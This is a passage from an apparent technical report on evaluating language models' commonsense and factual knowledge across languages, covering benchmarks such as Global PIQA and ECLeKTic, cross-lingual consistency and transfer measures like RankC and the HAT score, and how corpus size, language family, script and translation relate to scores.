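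Researchers could check this more directly by giving the same model each local question in English, as Ponti and colleagues did with XCOPA. English translations corrected by native speakers already exist for 126 of the 136 varieties. If a model missed a question about a Malagasy custom in both Malagasy and English, the likely cause would be missing local knowledge or a faulty question. Researchers would have to leave some questions out because, as the person who wrote a Hebrew set warns, translation may change which answer is correct.

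Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a comparison like this in *BLEnD*, a test of everyday questions about 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Models did better in the local language for cultures whose languages have a fair amount of text, but better in English for cultures with low-resource languages. So at least some of the errors in the low-resource languages came from the language rather than ignorance of the culture. SemEval-2026 Task 7, a competition for research teams, builds on this test.

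Dialects are another useful comparison because their speakers often share much of their everyday life with speakers of the standard language. On the shared questions of *Global PIQA*, the best score is 91% in Chakavian, spoken on the Croatian coast, against 99% in standard Croatian. It is 93% in the Slovenian dialect of Cerkno, against 100% in standard Slovenian. These differences are slightly larger than the margin of error. But scores in the Šariš dialect of Slovak and the Prlekija dialect of Slovenian are within two points of those in their standard languages, so the strongest models don't always do noticeably worse in a dialect.

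### Newer models and corrected questions

Models have improved on the local questions since October 2025, but the questions have changed too. In the first version, the best model scored below 90% in 18 of 116 varieties. In the revised version, which includes models from early 2026, the best model scored below 90% in 12 of 136. The score for Urhobo rose from 64% to 89%, while the score for Lingala rose only from 68% to 72%.

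Between the versions, the organisers also removed some contributors' work because of publication rules on sanctions. In a second check, native speakers changed 7.3% of the selected questions in the original language. They replaced 22 Malayalam questions that made no sense. The organisers had earlier found two sets in which many of the answer labels were reversed. Correcting seven questions on a 100-question test can move a score by as much as the margin of error, so part of the rise in Urhobo scores may come from better questions.

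Open models need more improvement than the best closed ones. On the shared questions, the best open-weight model in the study scores on average over 25 points lower in sub-Saharan African languages than in European or East Asian ones. The researchers tested open models only up to 120 billion parameters, which leaves out the largest.

Overall average scores on *Global PIQA* have little room left to rise. The website LLM Stats lists Gemini 3 Pro at 93.4%, Gemini 3 Flash at 92.8% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 89.8%. Gemini 3 Pro is about two points below the human average, though that average was measured in only 12 of the language varieties.

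Google's later publications leave the test out of their main results. It is missing from the table in Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, and from the company's tables for Gemini 4. One reason may be that scores are near the ceiling. A model can average above 90% and still be close to guessing in one language, so the scores for individual languages are more informative than another small rise in the average.

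### Fair questions of unequal difficulty

Local questions are fairer to each community because they are about the life its members lead. They may also better indicate how useful a model is. *Global PIQA* reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that results on localised tests agree more closely with people's judgements of models than results on translated tests do. But local authors in different countries have no common standard of difficulty. If a model scores 90% in Swahili and 96% in English, it could know less in Swahili, the Swahili questions could be trickier, or the difference could be due to chance, since it is within the margin of error.

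For mCSQA, Sakai and colleagues built a separate question set for each language in the same way, by having language models write the questions and people check them. This is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of authors, but the difficulty may still differ between languages. The models are also unlikely to write questions about local habits missing from their training data, and a test of cultural knowledge needs those questions most. A group writing Tamil questions for *Global PIQA* tried several leading models and found their drafts "consistently inadequate".

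Human scores would help more. If Lingala speakers got 95% on the questions where the best model gets 72%, the questions would be sound and the model would be missing something that ordinary speakers know. If they got 80%, much of the apparent gap would come from the questions. Recruiting a few speakers of each language to answer 100 questions takes much less work than writing the questions, and it would make sense to start with the languages where models score lowest.

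## Comparing answers to the same question in two languages

When a test has the same questions in two languages, researchers can check which questions a model gets right in each, as well as compare its average scores. A model may miss the same questions in Swahili as in English, plus some more. If the questions it misses in Swahili are largely unrelated to those it misses in English, that would suggest its knowledge in the two languages is largely separate.

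### How much agreement to expect

Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 90% accuracy in English and 70% in Swahili. If its errors in the two languages are unrelated, it is right in both on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the questions and wrong in both on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Each question has only one wrong option, so two wrong answers always match, and the model gives the same answer on 66% of the questions. The table compares this with the least and the most overlap that the two accuracies allow:

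| | Least overlap | Unrelated errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Right only in English | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| Right only in Swahili | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Wrong in both | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Same answer in both | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of the English successes also right in Swahili | 67% | 70% | 78% |

Unrelated errors would produce 66% agreement at these accuracies, so agreement of 66% is not evidence of shared knowledge. Agreement also can't exceed 80%, because the model is less accurate in Swahili. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the expected agreement. Even with the greatest possible agreement, kappa is therefore only (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41.

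Agreement above 66% doesn't prove transfer either, since some questions are easier than others in every language. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 100% accuracy in English and 90% in Swahili, and half are hard, with 80% and 50%. The model's average accuracies are still 90% and 70%. Even if the errors are unrelated within each half, its answers in the two languages match on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A model that had learned everything separately in each language could get this result.

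Errors in different languages are strongly related. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) reports GPT-4o's results on standard tests of physics concepts, with three attempts at each question in English. When all three English answers were wrong, GPT-4o answered the versions in other languages correctly 18% of the time. This rose to 33% with one correct English answer, 48% with two and 82% with three. Some of this link could come from transfer and some from questions that are hard in any language.

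### Scoring consistency

An early measure of consistency divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) point out in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* that this leaves out cases where the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. They proposed RankC, which compares how the model ranks all the candidate answers in the two languages.

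For each number *j* from 1 up to the number of candidates *N*, RankC takes the top *j* candidates in each language and finds the share that the two lists have in common, P@*j*. It then averages these shares, with most of the weight on the top of the ranking:

RankC = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · P@*j*, where *w*ⱼ = e^(*N*−*j*) / Σₖ e^(*N*−*k*)

For example, a model might be asked what people open when it rains, with "umbrella", "hat" and "glasses" as the candidates. The weights for P@1, P@2 and P@3 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model ranks the candidates in that order in English but swaps "umbrella" and "hat" in Swahili, P@1 is 0 because the top candidates differ. P@2 is 1 because the top two are the same pair, and P@3 is always 1 because it includes all three candidates. RankC is therefore 0.24 + 0.09, or about 0.33. If the model had kept "umbrella" first and swapped the other two, RankC would have been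 about 0.88.

Qi and colleagues applied the measure to facts about named entities in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per question. Average consistency was low in all the models they tested, and lowest in BLOOM-3b, at 25%. Random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16%, because long lists overlap by chance. Making BLOOM five times larger raised consistency by only about 2 points. The models are small by current standards, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

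RankC is less suitable for commonsense tests with few options. With two options, P@2 is always 1 and has a weight of 0.27, so a model that gave opposite answers in the two languages to every question would still score 27%. The 66% agreement in the example above would become a RankC score of 75%.

Han and colleagues add that it suits multiple-choice questions poorly because the order of the lower-ranked options is often irrelevant. One of Qi and colleagues' questions asks where Steve Jobs worked, and the candidates include Alexandria and Germany. Which of those a model ranks eighth hardly matters. For *MuBench*, Han and colleagues therefore count only how often the top answer is the same in both languages, whether right or wrong. They suggest reading this figure together with accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answers in both languages probably lacks the knowledge, while one whose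 answers differ is having trouble transferring it between languages.

Agreement between a model's answers in two languages tends to rise with accuracy, so one adjustment divides agreement by the model's mean accuracy in the two languages. This doesn't remove chance agreement. If the model guesses independently in each language among *m* options, its answers agree 1/*m* of the time and its accuracy is also 1/*m*, so its adjusted score is 1, the same as a perfect model's. The adjusted score can still show for which pairs of languages the answers agree unusually often, provided the model does much better than guessing in both.

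### Facts that are common in only one language

None of these measures can rule out that a model learned a fact separately in each language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier consistency tests and try to avoid the problem by choosing facts that are prominent in only one language.

ECLeKTic is built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions. One is about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Gemini wrote questions from the articles and translated each one into the other 11 languages, and people checked the questions and translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages. Because each article existed in only one edition, there is good reason to assume that a model learned the fact in that language, although the fact may also appear in other languages outside Wikipedia.

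Goldman and colleagues report two scores. *Overall success* is the share of cases in which the model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The *transfer score* is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language:

transfer score = (number right in both) / (number right in the source language)

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%, compared with 2.8% and 23.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall success kept rising with model size, but the transfer score largely levelled off at 14 billion parameters. The biggest models seem to have improved mainly by knowing more facts in the source language.

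The transfer score ignores how much a model knows. A model that knew only five facts, but in all 12 languages, would get 100%. The score also has the same problem with unrelated errors. In the Swahili example, it can only lie between 67% and 78%, and it is 70% if the errors are unrelated, so a score of 70% would add no information beyond the model's Swahili accuracy.

The test best separates knowledge from language when the prompt includes the source text. Gemini 2.0 Flash normally had an overall success rate of 34.5%, but this rose to 94.3% when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia passage in its original language. So the model could nearly always understand the question and carry an answer from one language to another, and its main difficulty was recalling the fact without the passage. Naming the source language raised the score from 34.5% to 41.4%, and adding the article's title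 raised it to 47.4%, so the model had stored some of the missing facts but needed a hint to recall them.

This doesn't show how well everyday knowledge transfers. Goldman and colleagues' annotators removed questions about general knowledge, because a model could have learned the answers in any language.

### The Hardness Adjusted Transfer score

Bajpai and colleagues found that accuracy in the target languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. This held across 20 models on ECLeKTic, on the corrected maths test and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that knows more therefore usually does better in every language, even if it is no better at transfer. Their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score compares models' performance in the target language on questions that are equally hard for them in the source language.

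The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times in the source language. The share of correct answers is the question's source pass rate, *S*. A question with a low pass rate is hard for that model.
2. Do the same in the target languages and average the results to get the target pass rate, *T*.
3. Plot *T* against *S* for all the questions and fit a straight line through the origin, *T* = *mS*. The slope *m* is the HAT score.

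The least-squares slope of a line through the origin is

*m* = Σ *SᵢTᵢ* / Σ *Sᵢ*²

For example, suppose a model's pass rates on three questions are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 in English and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in Swahili. The slope is (0.80 + 0.30 + 0.02) / (1.00 + 0.36 + 0.04) = 1.12 / 1.40 = 0.80, so the model succeeds roughly 80% as often in Swahili as in English.

The slope follows from a more general definition. A model's average target accuracy depends on how many easy and hard questions it faces:

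average target accuracy = ∫₀¹ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] *p*(*s*) d*s*

Here E[*T* | *S* = *s*] is the average target pass rate of questions with source pass rate *s*, and *p*(*s*) describes how common such questions are. A stronger model has more questions with a high *s*, which raises the average even if E[*T* | *S* = *s*] stays the same. Bajpai and colleagues remove this effect by giving every value of *s* the same weight:

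HAT score = 2 ∫₀¹ E[*T* | *S* = *s*] d*s*

With perfect transfer, the target pass rate equals the source pass rate. The integral of *s* from 0 to 1 is ½, so the factor of 2 makes the score 1. If E[*T* | *S* = *s*] is the straight line *ms*, the score is *m*.

The transfer score from ECLeKTic doesn't have this property. Suppose a model has perfect transfer and gets a certain question right half the time in each language. Even when its English answer is right, a separate attempt in Swahili will be right only half the time. In general, the chance of being right in both languages is *s* × *s*. If the pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the transfer score is

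∫₀¹ *s*² d*s* / ∫₀¹ *s* d*s* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

A model with no language gap would therefore appear to lose a third of its knowledge. The transfer score approaches 1 only when the model consistently gives the correct answer to nearly every question it knows.

### Results with the adjusted score

The HAT score changes the interpretation of some comparisons between models. These are two of Bajpai and colleagues' examples, with all figures in per cent except the gap, which is in points:

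| Test | Model | Target accuracy | Gap to source | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0 | 1.6 | 80.1 |
| ECLeKTic | GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4 | 2.4 | 82.2 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 1B | 14.2 | 2.7 | 58.4 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Gemma 3 27B | 39.4 | 6.4 | 77.2 |

The HAT score hardly changes between the two GPT-OSS models, but the older transfer score rises from 53.5% to 61.0%, which looks like clear progress. With Gemma, the gap more than doubles even though the HAT score improves by almost 19 points. The 1B model has a small gap because it scores only about 17% in English, so its score in another language can't be much lower.

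Newer models are close to parity on the two reasoning tests. Bajpai and colleagues divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. On questions not used to set up the comparison, the median HAT score rose from 90.7 in the older group to 97.6 in the newer group on the maths test, and from 73.2 to 88.4 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Factual recall also improved, with the median on ECLeKTic rising from 65.2 to 75.0, but it remains far from parity.

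The main analysis found no clear progress on ECLeKTic, but it allowed some newer models to be grouped with older ones if this made two straight lines fit the results better. That could hide an improvement in factual recall or exaggerate one in reasoning, so the division by date is fairer. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, scored 99.6 on the maths test, 98.8 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and 84.6 on ECLeKTic. Its ECLeKTic score fell to 74.2 with its reasoning set to a minimum.

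The results also differ by script:

| Test | Target shares the source's script | Different script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 79.1 | 61.7 | +17.4 |
| Corrected maths test | 89.6 | 89.1 | +0.5 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 79.0 | 80.9 | −1.9 |

Bajpai and colleagues suggest that script matters on ECLeKTic because the model has to recognise names written in another alphabet. Goldman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese questions asked in Japanese to 100% for German questions asked in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but uses the same alphabet.

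Everyday questions contain few unusual names, so a change of script might matter less for commonsense questions than for those in ECLeKTic. But the reasoning tests may understate the effect of changing script. Their source language is English, and the languages that share its alphabet include Swahili on both tests and Yoruba, Zulu and Wolof on MMLU-ProX-Lite. These languages have far less text than French or German, which probably lowers the same-script average.

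### Using the score for common sense

Bajpai and colleagues did not try their measure on a commonsense test. It could be useful there because gaps in commonsense scores also grow as models improve, but it would need some changes.

The biggest problem is guessing. Fitting a line through the origin means assuming that a question the model never gets right in English will never be right in Swahili. This is reasonable for a question about who dubs Brad Pitt, but not for one with two options, which the model can get right by chance. Of the physics questions that GPT-4o got wrong all three times in English, it still got 18% right in translation.

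Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers to a two-option test in English and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. In Swahili it knows nothing and guesses on every question. Its English pass rate is 1 on the known questions and about 0.5 on the others, while its Swahili pass rate is about 0.5 throughout. The slope is then

(0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5²) = 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.53

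This model has no usable knowledge in Swahili, yet its HAT score is 0.53. Correcting each pass rate for guessing before fitting the line would bring the score down to about zero. The same bias probably raises Gemma 3 1B's 58.4, because its accuracy of 14.2% in the target languages is not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

Bajpai and colleagues also tested the fit without requiring the line to pass through the origin. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the median share of the variation that the line explained rose from 0.77 to 0.89. On ECLeKTic, which has no options to guess from, it rose less, from 0.81 to 0.86. The ranking of models hardly changed on either test, so a line through the origin may be good enough for deciding which model transfers better, even if the score itself is too high.

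Noise in the pass rates has the opposite effect. With ten attempts, a question whose true pass rate is 0.5 will often come out as 0.3 or 0.7. Random errors in *S* flatten the fitted line because they add to Σ*S*² without adding to Σ*ST*. If transfer is perfect, the expected slope is about 0.95 instead of 1 when the true pass rates are evenly spread, and about 0.71 when every question has a true pass rate of 0.2. Weak models could therefore appear to transfer poorly mainly because their answers in the source language are unreliable.

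The flattening caused by noise seems modest in the published results. When Bajpai and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 5, 10 and 20 attempts per question, its score on the maths test rose from 80.6 to 82.6 to 83.6, as expected if noise were flattening the line. On the other two tests, its score changed by at most two points, in no clear direction. But the scores are imprecise when a model gets few questions right. For example, Gemma 3 1B has a HAT score of 48.2 on ECLeKTic, with a 95% interval from 34.9 to 61.0.

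Very easy tests are also a problem because they leave few questions of medium difficulty to determine the line. Many models get nearly every maths question right in English on every attempt. The ranking of models changed much more on the maths test than on the other two when the line was not forced through the origin. Strong models also get nearly all everyday questions right in English, so a commonsense version would need harder questions.

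Even with all these changes, a high HAT score would show only that a model is about as reliable in Swahili as in English on the same questions. The model could have learned the same facts separately in each language, so the score would not prove transfer in the strict sense.

### Missing knowledge or less reliable answers

The pass rates can also help show how a model fails in the target language. It may settle on a wrong answer, or it may still favour the right one but give it less reliably. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that this lower reliability accounts for most of the gap. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, gave the example of Kreeda Bharti's founding year.

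A three-option question illustrates their account of the process. Suppose a language model chooses the right answer with probability 0.80 in English and each wrong one with probability 0.10. If the scores behind these probabilities are half as far apart in Swahili, the probabilities become about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. A single attempt is then right much less often in Swahili, but the most frequent answer over many attempts will almost always be right in both languages. If a wrong option had the highest probability in Swahili, taking the most frequent answer would only make that wrong answer more certain.

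Piratla and colleagues tested this with ten answers per question from each of several models. As they combined more answers, the results in the source and target languages became more alike. They estimate that the variance explanation fits about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of questions in a version of the MMLU exam where some answer options are in other languages. On ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year, combining answers made the difference in accuracy between source and target languages statistically insignificant for three of four models.

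When a model gave the same answer nearly every time in the source language, its most frequent answer in the target language usually matched. The variance explanation predicts this, because a strongly preferred answer should remain the most frequent even if the distribution of answers flattens somewhat. If the knowledge were available in only one language, a model's confidence in that language would not make its answer in another more likely to match.

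Setting the model's temperature to zero is not a substitute for voting. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered 1986 to the Kreeda Bharti question, whose correct answer is 1992. At the usual temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7.

In another experiment, they gave the model five translations of the question alongside the original and asked for a single answer. These are the accuracies on ECLeKTic, in per cent, with the gap in points:

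| Model | Source / target, question alone | Gap | Source / target, with translations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 / 49.0 | 10.9 | 57.6 / 54.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 / 58.6 | 6.0 | 65.9 / 62.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3 / 30.9 | 13.4 | 51.4 / 42.9 | 8.5 |

This is weaker evidence for the variance explanation than the repeated answers. The translations did not include the source language's script, but they could still help a model recognise a name it couldn't identify in the target language. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 models, writing names in their source-language form recovered 60–70% of the accuracy lost in translation. Trouble with names therefore accounts for much of the gap on ECLeKTic, whether it makes the model's answers wrong or only unreliable.

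The translations also didn't help everywhere. For questions that came from Hebrew or Indonesian and were asked in one of those two languages, GPT-5's overall success, as Goldman and colleagues use the term, fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. (Piratla and colleagues call this the "transfer score".) Only about 60 questions come from these languages, so the result is uncertain. Piratla and colleagues caution that their analysis may not apply to languages with little training text, which have the largest commonsense gaps.

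*MSQA* (2026), a test of local facts, interprets repeated answers less optimistically, because an occasional success can make a model seem to know something it doesn't. Translating its questions into English and letting models look up information helped only modestly. Only 43 of the 913 non-English questions had direct evidence for their answers in English, so in most cases a model had little English knowledge to draw on. English evidence isn't this scarce for everyday physical facts, but it may be for local customs.

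Guessing makes the two explanations hard to separate on commonsense tests. A model that knows nothing about a two-option question may pick each option half the time, while one with a weak preference for the right answer might pick it 55% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 400 attempts at a single question to tell these models apart. They could pool many questions instead, but they would learn only that the model has some knowledge on average, not which facts it knows.

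The term "variance" also doesn't explain what causes the errors, and Piratla and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Scarce text in the target language could make a model less reliable at interpreting a question or at retrieving the right answer. Either problem could produce more scattered answers.

### Checking whether the model understands the question

Before concluding that a model lacks everyday knowledge in a language, researchers can test whether it understands simple sentences in that language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in 12 languages, using short yes-or-no questions that require almost no world knowledge. In one item, the model reads that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then answers whether Mary deceived Lucy.

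There were 40 such items, which trained linguists adapted into their native languages. The researchers put each item to three models and to 40 native speakers per language, 480 people in all. These are some of the estimated accuracies:

| | Spanish | Italian | English | Greek | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% | 82% | 72% | 59% |
| Grok-3 | 92% | 91% | 91% | 66% | 59% |
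| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 93% | 75% | 63% | 51% |

People did well in every language, so the Japanese items were not unusually confusing. But the models did little better in Japanese than the 50% expected from guessing. A low score on a Japanese commonsense test could therefore come from the model misreading the sentences.

However, a comprehension test like this can't fully explain commonsense scores. GPT-4o did as well in Japanese as in English on the easiest questions in *mSCoRe*, even though it had trouble with Japanese sentences about who deceived whom. The comprehension items require keeping track of several people's roles, whereas many everyday questions can be answered from the main words alone. The scoring also counted replies such as "unclear" as wrong, so noncommittal answers may have lowered some scores.

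A closer control would test comprehension with the commonsense questions themselves, as Goldman and colleagues did with the Wikipedia passages. For a question about why someone packed an item in bubble wrap, researchers could add the sentence "People use bubble wrap to protect fragile things" in the same language as the question. If the model still failed, the likely causes would be the language, the translation or the answer format. If it succeeded only with the added sentence, it would probably lack the fact or have trouble recalling it.

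Moskvina and colleagues also asked each question three times per run, which provides a small test of the variance explanation. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3 were often wrong, but they were more consistent than people in whether they got an item right. Their errors look like stable misreadings rather than random variation, and taking a vote among repeated answers would not correct stable errors. The variance explanation may fit factual recall in well-resourced languages better than it fits comprehension.

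English wasn't clearly the best language for any of the three models. It ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, while Grok-3 did about equally well in its top five languages, which included English. Spanish and Italian were consistently among the best. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that how models split words into tokens may favour some languages, but they didn't test this directly.

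Results on other tests depend on what the questions are about. GPT-4o did best in English on 27 of the 36 physics tests available in English and at least one other language. For questions about local facts, *MultiLoKo* (2025) found that models usually did better in the local language than in English, except in Hindi. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* reports a similar split. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, was highest when both the question and the answer were in English. On LSQA, where each question is tied to the content of a particular language, models did best when they used that language throughout.

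The strongest models sometimes score slightly higher in other languages than in English, even on translated tests. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash's average across the other 28 languages was 1.4 points above its English score, and the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. The gap from English can therefore be negative, and English may not be the best baseline for every kind of everyday knowledge.

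## Correlations with training data, language family and script

Researchers can also collect scores for many languages and check what the low-scoring ones have in common. These languages often have little training text, come from families distant from English, or use a non-Latin script. But any of these properties can lower a score even if the model has the everyday knowledge the questions test.

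A small Swahili corpus gives a model fewer everyday facts to learn in Swahili and less practice at understanding Swahili questions. A correlation between corpus size and accuracy doesn't show which of these lowers the score.

A correlation with relatedness to English is ambiguous in the same way. The German word *Glas* looks like "glass", and similar words and grammar may help a model connect a German question with something it learned in English. The model could then do better in German than in Japanese even if it was trained on equal amounts of text in both languages and no facts were missing in either.

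### Corpus size and translation on the Mickey Probe

Lin and colleagues published their Mickey Probe scores with the amount of text in each language in XLM-R's training corpus and the average similarity between the English sentences and their back-translations. They concluded that translation quality was not a factor, because every model scored higher in Chinese than in Vietnamese although Chinese had the lower similarity. They also doubted that corpus size mattered much, because XLM-R scored lower in Russian than in German despite being trained on far more Russian text.

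Both arguments rest on a few pairs of languages, and the similarity scores for Chinese and Vietnamese differ by only 0.003. These are the figures for all 11 languages:

| Language | XLM-R Large accuracy | Corpus (GB) | Back-translation similarity | Accuracy of always choosing the shortest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0% | 300.8 | 1.000 | 23.2% |
| Spanish | 63.7% | 53.3 | 0.935 | 31.0% |
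| Dutch | 63.1% | 29.3 | 0.933 | 31.7% |
| German | 62.0% | 66.6 | 0.937 | 27.2% |
| French | 59.5% | 56.8 | 0.934 | 35.8% |
| Chinese | 55.9% | 46.9 | 0.879 | 25.1% |
| Italian | 53.4% | 30.2 | 0.936 | 29.9% |
| Russian | 50.0% | 278.0 | 0.901 | 18.6% |
| Bulgarian | 47.0% | 57.5 | 0.901 | 22.0% |
| Vietnamese | 45.3% | 137.3 | 0.882 | 15.5% |
| Hindi | 44.0% | 20.2 | 0.869 | 20.7% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two columns order the languages. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a language's two ranks and *n* is the number of languages, the formula is

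ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The following correlations were calculated for this report from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. For accuracy and corpus size, the squared rank differences add up to 184, so ρ is 1 − 1104/1320, or 0.16. For accuracy and back-translation similarity, ρ is 0.76.

Including English inflates both correlations. Nobody translated the English sentences, so their similarity is 1 by definition. Without English, the correlation is −0.12 for corpus size and 0.68 for translation quality. The published figures therefore don't rule out translation quality. They don't rule out corpus size either, because with 11 languages the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.16 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7.

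But the high correlation with back-translation similarity doesn't show that poor translation lowered the scores. Apart from English, the languages fall into two clusters. German, Dutch, French, Italian and Spanish have similarities between 0.933 and 0.937 and an average accuracy of about 60%. The other five have similarities between 0.869 and 0.901 and an average accuracy of about 48%. The correlation is −0.30 within the first cluster and 0.38 within the second. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the Germanic and Romance languages and the other five, and anything else that separates these two groups would correlate with accuracy about as well.

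Sentence length has an even stronger correlation with accuracy. Among the ten translated languages, the accuracy of always choosing the shortest sentence has a rank correlation of 0.81 with XLM-R Large's accuracy. The pseudo-log-likelihood favours short sentences, so XLM-R may do better in Dutch than in Vietnamese partly because the true sentence is more often the shortest in Dutch. Lin and colleagues judged that length has little influence on the scores overall, but it could still affect which languages score highest.

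The easiest languages differed between the five models tested, but the overall difficulty rankings were similar. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 for no agreement between rankings and 1 for complete agreement, is 0.74 for the ten translated languages. XLM-R was trained on web text, while mBERT and XLM-100 were trained on Wikipedia. The agreement could come from the test items, which were the same for every model, or from something the two kinds of corpus have in common. Four of the models also form two closely related pairs, which somewhat inflates the agreement.

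### Kinship and corpus size on X-CSQA

On X-CSQA, the correlation between XLM-R Large's accuracy and corpus size is 0.52 across all 16 languages. It falls to 0.11 when English, Urdu and Swahili are excluded. English has the most text and the highest score, while Urdu and Swahili have the least text and the lowest scores.

This may be because extra text helps most when a language has very little. Conneau and colleagues found that a model of this type usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language at all. Swahili, with 1.6 GB, is not far above that minimum, whereas the 13 languages in the middle all have at least 20 GB.

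Family separates these 13 languages much better than corpus size does:

| | Germanic and Romance | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese | Russian, Polish, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese |
| Average X-CSQA accuracy | 58.5% | 51.0% |
| Average X-CODAH accuracy | 59.7% | 54.7% |
| Mean corpus size | 48 GB | 89 GB |
| Median corpus size | 51 GB | 47 GB |

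The two groups' scores don't overlap on either test. On X-CSQA, the lowest score in the first group is 56.1% (German) and the highest in the second is 53.9% (Polish). The mean corpus sizes exaggerate the contrast, because Russian and Vietnamese account for two thirds of the text in the second group. The median corpus size is about the same in both groups.

Corpus size also differs from the amount of text used in training, because XLM-R's sampling rule favoured languages with smaller corpora. Russian was sampled only about 1.5 times as often as German, although its corpus is four times as large. The rule keeps the languages in roughly the same order, so it hardly affects a rank correlation, but it reduces the advantage of a large corpus.

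The first six languages could score higher because they are related to English and share many words and grammatical patterns with it. But translation into related languages is also easier. DeepL translated the questions into all six, while Google translated them into Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese. The four other DeepL languages (Russian, Polish, Chinese and Japanese) average 52.2%, still 6 points below the first group, so the change of translation system can't explain the whole difference. However, DeepL may well translate better into French than into Japanese.

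Script is a weaker explanation for the advantage. Polish and Vietnamese use Latin letters, but their scores (53.9% and 51.4%) are close to those for Russian (52.1%) and Chinese (52.7%), which do not. This suggests that Latin script alone is not enough to produce the advantage.

The quality of the training text may matter too. XLM-R did worse in French than in Dutch on the Mickey Probe, although it was trained on twice as much French text. Lin and colleagues suggest that text quality or the token vocabulary might be the reason. A model would learn less about everyday life from a large corpus of repetitive advertising than from a smaller one of stories and conversations. The published tables include no measure of text quality.

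The explanations can't be separated with these languages because the six in the first group are all related to English, use Latin letters, have at least 29 GB of text, and had their questions translated by DeepL. Adding Afrikaans, a Germanic language with far less text online, would help separate the effect of relatedness to English from that of corpus size. Indonesian would help separate it from the effect of script, because it is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters and has plenty of text.

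### Predictors that move together

Researchers often try to solve this problem with a regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. But if two properties nearly always occur together, the data contain few cases that show what one does without the other. With two predictors whose correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by

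1 / (1 − *r*²)

When two predictors correlate at *r* = 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 5.3, so the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A property can then look unimportant only because its estimate is imprecise.

The estimates can also be hard to interpret. Moskvina and colleagues modelled GPT-4o's accuracy on their comprehension test using each language's distance from English, distance from Spanish, script and number of speakers. Accuracy fell with distance from Spanish, as one might expect, but rose slightly with distance from English. Taken literally, this suggests that if two languages are equally far from Spanish, GPT-4o will score higher on the one less like English.

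A likelier explanation is that the two distances are correlated. Languages close to Spanish tend to be fairly close to English too, so distance from Spanish may account for most of the benefit of being a western European language. English also scored well below Spanish, which would push the estimate for distance from English in the unexpected direction. With only 12 languages, a few cases like this can determine its sign.

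### Counting related languages as separate cases

Most significance tests assume that each language is an independent case. If that were true on X-CSQA, and family made no difference, the chance of the six Germanic and Romance languages taking the top six of the 13 places would be 1 in 1,716, so their ranking would be very strong evidence that family matters.

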